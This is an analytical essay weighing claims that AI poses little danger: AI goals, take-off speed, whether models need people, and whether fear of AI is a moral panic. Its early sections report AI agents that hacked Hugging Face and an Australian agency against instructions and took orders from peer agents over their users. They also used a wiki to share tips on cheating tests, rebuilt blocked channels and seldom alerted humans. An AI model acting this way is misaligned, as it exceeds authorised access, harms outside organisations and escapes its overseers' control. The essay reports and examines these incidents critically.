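The agents violated OpenAI's instructions, and few seem to have misread them. OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified weakness, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

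Some agents may have taken orders from one another instead. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and agents on the message board assigned tasks, set deadlines and vetoed plans. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, but another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

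A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email manipulative. But METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

OpenAI traces part of this behavior to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Such cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The developers wanted agents to solve tasks, but they rewarded high scores, and some of the resulting agents pursued the scores. This is direct evidence for a mechanism that people had previously argued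 for mostly by analogy with evolution.

The investigation had serious limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. These problems leave the percentages and the agents' motives uncertain, but they cast little doubt on whether the attack happened, since Hugging Face detected it separately.

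### Attacks during ordinary work

A sceptic could still say that OpenAI's hacking agents hacked because they were given hacking tasks with their safeguards off. OpenAI's own follow-up test partly supports this. The rate at which a model attacked outside systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, but the result suggests that the setting strongly affects how often a model makes such attacks.

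Other incidents happened during more routine work. OpenAI's agents were supposed to look things up on the web without writing to it, but from May they used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, many of which gave tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent directed the others to a backup. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the system had failed to follow human intentions, and said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it resembled cases already made public (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report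 exposed another incident*).

In September the Australian government said that OpenAI's agents had hacked an agency holding Medicare data in June and seen non-public information. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes this case and the findings of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce found that agents working on ordinary data-retrieval tasks had attacked other public websites, including that of Australia's health statistics institute, when the public pages did not give them what they were looking for. It found strong evidence of such attempts from as early as March.

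By September 26 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about "misaligned agent activity", though some of them may not have been successfully attacked (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026)). California sued the company in November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026)), but no court has ruled on that allegation.

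### How much of the "no will" argument survives

The claim that AI has no goals is false in the sense that matters for safety. In early July, agents overloaded the software store. OpenAI's security team blocked a route the agents had used to gain control of the store and later rebuilt the store, which also wiped the agents' first message board. By July 8, agents had built a new board by another method and were back on the internet. They worked around the obstacles, which a toaster does not do. The agents had learned from earlier training that such boards were possible, but a goal that comes from training still steers what a system does.

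The incidents also count against treating the fear of AI as a category error. Breaking into a company against instructions to find out how to cheat on an exam is fairly close to the devious behavior that Andreessen told Stratechery would change his mind, though still far from hiring a hitman.

His claim that AI lacks an animal's drive to survive has held up much better. Agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help others. One that had little hope of passing its task wrote, "Sacrifice rational." LeCun's view that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate has also held up. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights, as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts, but METR's account gives no sign that they valued power for its own sake. None of this evidence bears on whether AI feels anything.

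None of these tests or incidents shows that an AI wants to kill people. The closest is Anthropic's server-room scenario, in which the death was fictional and was a means of preventing the model's replacement. METR found that the agents it studied tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents were also nowhere near able to overpower humanity. The programmer Armin Ronacher considers them a nuisance and does not expect AI to cause extinction. He writes in *P(doom)* (2026) that these systems "can be turned off when we figure out where they are". OpenAI stopped the agents behind the July attack, but only recognized them as its own nine days after the first break-in. It announced stricter controls on August 18, and Transluce found signs of similar activity, including failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, as late as mid-September.

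## The claim that progress is gradual and people stay in charge

Today's agents are far too weak to overpower humanity, so the danger depends partly on how quickly they improve and how long they still need people. David Sacks addressed both questions in a post on X on August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with the post and reprinted it in full in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on Marginal Revolution.

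As Sacks described those narratives, the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He saw the opposite happening, as the leading models had similar benchmark scores, kept overtaking one another, were each developing their own strengths, and all needed people to prompt them and check their output. He added that the "AI race is highly dynamic so this could change."

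Anish Acharya, a partner at a16z who invests in consumer technology, defended a similar view on a podcast in September 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) published a transcript in *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026). Acharya said that AI laboratories are not seeing true recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI so that each generation speeds up the next. He described an "autocatalytic" effect, in which laboratories use AI to improve how they develop it. He thinks models are improving faster than ever but expects no sudden take-off.

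Each of these claims would lower the risk if it were true, and events since then allow at least a provisional verdict on each.

| Claim | Why it would lower the risk | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No rapid take-off through self-improvement | People have time to notice problems and fix them | True so far, undecided as a forecast |
| The leading models are bunched together | Rivals can hold any one dangerous system in check | Borne out for public models, unknown for unreleased ones |
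| Models are becoming specialized | No single system has every ability that a takeover requires | Contradicted |
| Models need people to prompt them and verify their work | A system that stalls without people cannot push them aside | Borne out for work that takes judgment, much weaker for well-defined tasks |
| Laboratories speed up research with AI, but without true recursive self-improvement | Each gain stays limited and does not feed a larger one | Undecided |

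### How fast models are improving

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here β sets how steeply the chance falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

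The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) put GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes, so that was roughly the longest when Sacks wrote. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

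Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, so another year at that pace would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Progress has been gradual in that the points lie close to a smooth curve, but the curve is so steep that people have little time to prepare.

The figures are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on some of the early growth, but the growth since March 2025 has been above that range. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much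 the results depend on uncertain estimates of human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work were also doubling every 3.6 months,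 a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. This is good evidence against the shortest forecasts, but it still shows models getting better at real work.

Progress has also been uneven. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. A seven-month jump in one skill is far from a take-off, but it can matter a great deal to people who planned their defenses around the trend.

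### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Sacks was right that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but the best-known take-off scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), did not expect one by then. Published that April, it describes AI taking over its own development during 2027, so Sacks declared the forecast wrong about two years before its date. His evidence also could not settle whether a take-off would come later. Until AI does a large share of the research, companies that employ similar people and buy similar chips should produce similar models either way.

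The best evidence so far on AI's share of the research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

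Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

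A doubled pace implies that AI speeds up researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, explains why in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better ideas and more computing power. If only the ideas speed up, they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding ideas takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve.

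These numbers depend on a very simple model and on employees' impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment in which researchers tried to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment covers a single task and compares two AI models, so it cannot confirm a tenfold gain over working without AI, but it shows a large gain from one model to a newer one.

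Acharya could accept all this, since he says laboratories are using AI to improve their research. But his chosen word is odd, because in chemistry an autocatalytic reaction is one whose product speeds it up, and such reactions can run away. His disagreement with people who expect a take-off is about whether the gains will keep growing.

Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to double some measure of its models' capability, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The next three would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and any number of doublings would fit into five years. (If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and r is less than 1, the total can never exceed 12/(1 − r) months.) Limits on chips and electricity would eventually stop this, but perhaps only after the models had become far more capable than people. If AI instead speeds up research only once,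 the laboratory might double capability every six months from then on, with no further acceleration. A laboratory that has just become twice as fast could be on either path.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, makes the same distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but has become only moderately more confident that a runaway will follow. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels most of the benefit of extra labor, but it does not rule out that a shortage will do so later. Acharya and his opponents are both more confident about this than the evidence justifies.

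Acharya also argues that the economy absorbs new technology slowly. He says that life in his small hometown has hardly changed, and that a data center full of PhDs would not make a pizza chain grow exponentially. He is probably right about the pizza chain, but a dangerous system could do harm before it spread through the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. Acharya's interviewer cited that attack as a sign of slow take-off because people had been monitoring the models, but OpenAI was slow to recognize the agents as its own.

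### Bunched together, but not specialized

Sacks's claim about competition has held up well. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second with 55 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Moonshot had promised to let anyone download its model, which also fits Sacks's prediction that open models would play a major role.

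Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a one-time jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration, but that its internal models rule out this reading. If one company were pulling ahead with models it had not released, outsiders might learn of it late.

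Even a real balance of power offers limited protection. Sacks quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects many similarly capable combinations of people and AI to keep one another in check. For that to work, somebody must notice a dangerous system in time, and the rival systems must not share its faults, which they might because companies train them in similar ways. The balance also does little against deliberate misuse, because a terrorist needs help from only one of the many equally strong models, and anybody can download one of them.

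The prediction that AI models would specialize has failed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products, which look specialized, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Before its release, that model helped with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black-hole physics, and put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Companies' models still differ in personality and in their best subjects, but a leading model now combines abilities that Sacks expected in separate ones.

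### What models still need people for

The Remote Labor Index tests how well AI agents can complete real freelance projects without help. Human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, two months after Sacks's post. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents still fail on most projects, so clients would need someone to check the work, but the best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

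Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to define. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results support Acharya's view that AI can make progress toward a goal but people still have to choose the goal.

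However, an agent that still needs people may not obey them. It may be unable to finish a project to a client's satisfaction but still able to break into a server without being told to. Sacks's claim that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, which no person had asked for.

### The forecasts of those who warn

People who warn about AI have also made bad predictions. In 2001, the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expected to build an AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, that would surpass humans. No such AI appeared in that period. This is a reason for caution about Yudkowsky's confident claims about AI, though he was in his early twenties at the time of the prediction.

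*AI 2027* also overestimated progress in its first year. Its scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by the summer of 2025, but the best score by then was about 75%. Two of its forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that.

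A year later the same people erred in the other direction. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had hardly changed its forecasts in its August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group now infers from METR's work at Anthropic that progress is running at 1.7 times its historical pace. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of progress reaching that pace by November.

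It has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Three months before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline, and he gave even odds of the first milestone before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's heavily redacted report on one company, so a mistake in that report could move the forecasts back.

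Sacks took less risk of being wrong, because his post mostly described the present and allowed that things could change. Warnings about AI also vary in how easily they could be proven wrong. An undated prediction that superhuman AI will kill everyone can't be, because it could always come true later. Cotra was more specific. Early in 2026, she guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that agents would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. With four weeks left in the year, the longest time horizon METR has measured is 27 hours.

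## The claim that fear of AI is a moral panic

In a September 2026 interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), David Sacks said of the public's fear of AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes the fuller phrase, "almost like a moral panic". He added that there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, though he was open to seeing some.

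Marc Andreessen also called fear of AI a moral panic in June 2023. The claim has three versions. In the first, the fear is the latest in a long line of false alarms about technology. In the second, it is the creed of an apocalyptic cult, and in the third, rich donors paid for it. All three address why people are afraid, not how dangerous AI is.

### Where the term comes from

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He studied the British reaction to disturbances between Mods and Rockers, two youth groups, in seaside towns in the 1960s. The press exaggerated the trouble, and respectable people treated it as a symptom of national decline. Cohen called the people cast as villains in such episodes "folk devils".

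Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in 1994. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarizes them:

- Concern: some conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people cast those responsible as folk devils.
- Consensus: the reaction is broad and unified.
- Disproportionality: people exaggerate the conduct or the threat.
- Volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and can fade just as fast.

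In 1941 an American pediatrician, Mary Preston, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared the way many of them listened to the way an alcoholic drinks. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), describes how such episodes recur with new technologies in a cycle of four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists begin almost from scratch, because they have no theory left over from the last technology. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about something newer.

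Orben partly blames technological determinism, the belief that technology transforms society while society can do little to steer it. She thinks it underlies utopian hopes as well as fears. Sacks himself expressed a version of this belief when he told CNN (2025) that resisting AI was like "telling the tides to stop".

### How well the fear of AI fits

Many American adults are concerned about AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Both polls came before the attack on Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. When he resigned, Coxon said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according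 to *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (Rozen, 2026). Within a week of his resignation, AI was the top story on the American networks' evening news. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), published on a conservative media-criticism site, accused two of the networks of echoing hysterical fears.

Hostility fits fear of AI less well. The Mods and Rockers were young outsiders whom respectable society condemned, whereas the supposed villains in AI are rich companies, and many of the people raising the alarm work for them. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). People who fear extinction from AI also expect to die themselves,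 whereas Orben notes that critics in a technology panic tend to regard themselves as immune and fear for others, such as children.

There is no consensus that AI poses an existential danger. The president, his adviser and some of the country's best-known investors dismiss the danger, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) blames AI for pollution, fake nude images and disinformation, but considers talk of extinction hype. Garland argues that societies rarely react unanimously any more, and that moral panics now often become culture wars, in which the accused fight back. His description of culture wars fits the AI dispute better than Cohen's description of panics does.

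Fear of AI only partly shows the volatility of a moral panic. News coverage surged in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, but public fear stayed at about the same level from the first surge to the summer of 2025, which does not look much like panic. Pew's figure went from 52% in 2023 to 50%, and YouGov's went from 46% to 43%.

Unfamiliarity is another common explanation for fear of new technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people who have personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some parents worry about chatbots, but it does not explain the fears of Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who know AI better than almost anyone. People who devote their careers to AI might overrate its power, but not because it is unfamiliar to them.

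### Out of proportion to what?

The remaining criterion, disproportionality, is decisive. Anyone who calls the fear of AI a panic first needs an estimate of the danger, because whether a reaction is disproportionate depends on how large the danger is. Sacks considers it small, and told The Hugh Hewitt Show that he was "not that worried" about AI becoming a catastrophic technology. If he is right, much of the alarm is excessive. But that conclusion depends entirely on his low estimate, and calling the fear a panic gives nobody a new reason to accept that estimate. Someone who agrees with the median AI researcher that there is a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad could find the same public reaction too calm.

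Sociologists have struggled with this problem for decades. Garland accepts that researchers can often measure how common some conduct is, but he says disputes about proportion are hard to settle when they concern a potential threat. One of his examples is Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to write a book debunking the fear of child pornography on the internet, but concluded from the evidence that the problem was real and neglected. Another is Jock Young, possibly the first scholar to use "moral panic" in print, who later criticized colleagues on the left for using the idea to play down crime. Cohen came to stress that the label involves a value judgment, and in *Whose side were we on?* (2011) he allows that moral panics can be good as well as bad.

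The concept of moral panic is still useful. Goode defends it by citing the scare over LSD, in which researchers could identify sensational anecdotes and bogus claims one by one. People can identify exaggerated claims about AI in the same way. For example, a headline that presents Anthropic's staged blackmail test as a real crime is an exaggeration, whatever the chance of extinction. Correcting the headline makes the public better informed but does not change that chance.

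### One more technology panic

Andreessen writes that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to automobiles, radio and the internet, "has sparked a moral panic". As evidence, he cites the Pessimists Archive, an online project that collects old newspaper articles and other records of fears about new inventions.

Suppose he is right about "every". Probability theory has a simple rule for how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

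odds of danger after the evidence = odds before × P(panic if dangerous) / P(panic if harmless)

If every important technology sets off a panic, both probabilities on the right are 1, and the odds stay the same. The public's alarm is then no evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. This is a fair point against anyone who treats the alarm as evidence of danger.

The effects of past technologies are more relevant than the panics about them. Most of these technologies did far more good than harm, which is a reason to expect the same of a new one. But some also caused serious harm. Automobiles are on Andreessen's list, and road crashes kill more than a million people a year. The record is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to study it if an earlier technology had wiped out humanity.

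In his notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. The archive collects fears that now look silly, so readers cannot use it to estimate what share of fears were mistaken.

Many past warnings about technology were correct. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison the public, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898. Asbestos has since caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would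 destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the layer is recovering. When people prevent a disaster by acting on a correct warning, the warning can later look like a false alarm.

Sacks told Fox Business that AI "has become the new climate change", meaning a supposed catastrophe that serves as a reason for government intervention. The example is unfortunate, because the evidence that people are heating the planet is overwhelming. *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change* (Brisman and South, 2015) even uses Cohen's ideas to study the organized efforts to cast doubt on that evidence.

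Andreessen argues that this is not the first panic about AI, and links to a Pessimists Archive piece that calls the mathematician Norbert Wiener the original AI doomer. In 1960 Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. His warning has aged well, since OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it rewarded high scores and got agents that cheated.

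Other worries about AI may well fade. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some current concerns could follow the pattern of the "privacy panic cycles" over portable cameras and, later, drones. But fading concern is weak evidence that there was nothing to worry about, because people also stop worrying about a loss once they are used to it.

### A count of alleged false alarms

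The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has looked systematically for false alarms. Its 2001 report on early warnings covered cases in which authorities had acted too late. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The agency returned to the question in a second volume in 2013, which also included new chapters on ignored warnings about leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke.

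In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of that volume, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found the cases through literature searches and interviews, though a few books supplied most of them. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or against national reviews and journal articles where there were none. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

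| Verdict | Number of the 88 cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | About a third | Brain tumors from mobile phones |
| Not a regulatory false alarm for some other reason | Most of the remaining third | The MMR vaccine and autism (no regulation), nitrites in cured meat (a trade-off between two risks) |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

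The swine flu case shows that a false alarm is not always a panic. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Every known new strain of flu had led to a major epidemic, so officials had good reason to worry. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Others thought distributing it would then take too long, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. Stockpiling the vaccine and waiting would have been a better response.

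The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, objected in a piece on Cambridge Network that the definition was too narrow and the confidence threshold subjective. It had a point. The baseless belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism led parents to leave children unprotected, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it because no government had restricted the vaccine. Andreessen's claim is about irrational fear, which can do harm without any regulation. Some of the unsettled cases have also become clearer. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

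The four false alarms among the 88 cases, less than 5%, don't show how often alarms in general are false, since the list included only alarms that somebody had already dismissed. About a third of those dismissals were wrong. That is a reason to check when Andreessen or Sacks calls something a panic, but it doesn't establish the chance that they are wrong about AI. The cases involve chemicals, foods and diseases, whose victims researchers can count. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced" goes further than their sample allows. A mistaken label on saccharin also does much less harm than a mistaken halt to AI would.

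### An apocalyptic cult

Andreessen's second version of the claim is about the people who worry about AI. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation after which everything will be different, and adds references to AI in square brackets. He labels the transformation "the arrival of AI" and lists bans on AI and airstrikes on data centers as the dramatic events that could avert disaster. He reminds readers that California has produced many cults, including the Manson Family, and that some turned violent.

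Andreessen has some evidence for calling the movement an apocalyptic cult. Several people who lived or worked among the Bay Area's AI safety groups have described an unhealthy atmosphere, and he links to one such account. The call for airstrikes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. But Jacobs objects that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as typical, when he is about as extreme as critics of AI get. The cult description is a poor fit for a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and so thinks we will probably be fine.

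The definition is also loose enough to apply to Andreessen. He too expects AI to transform society, and writes that if it kept replacing human labor, the result would be "a straight spiral up to a material utopia".

A better test for a cult is how its members respond when events contradict them. *AI 2027* has publicly graded its own predictions and changed its dates as new evidence came in. Some people who predict doom are less willing to commit to specifics, but it is wrong to call everyone who worries about AI part of a cult.

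### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks favors the third version. In November 2025 he wrote on X that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt calculates that a few donors connected with effective altruism have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no grassroots.

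This is a lot of money, and it has surely amplified warnings about AI. But the total includes research as well as advocacy, and Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety work at AI companies. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If he is right, much of the public's fear of AI is not the fear of extinction that the donors are accused of funding.

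Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed minds. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI would do more good than harm. The figures come from an Ipsos survey that Stanford University published in its 2025 AI Index. In the same survey, the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, so Americans were not unusual among rich Western countries. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, even as warnings about extinction became prominent. Ipsos also cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The donors may still have had some influence, but this comparison is poor evidence of it.

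In September 2026 Sacks repeated the charge at a Politico event, echoing the president's dismissal of AI fears that week. Rozen reported that Sacks accused advocacy campaigns and the media of following a "fear-mongering playbook". Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Tenbarge, who suspects the AI companies of spreading fear for profit, adds that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only a few weeks or months.

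### Motives and arguments

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. He was right that benzene is a ring, even though dreams are a very unreliable source of chemistry.

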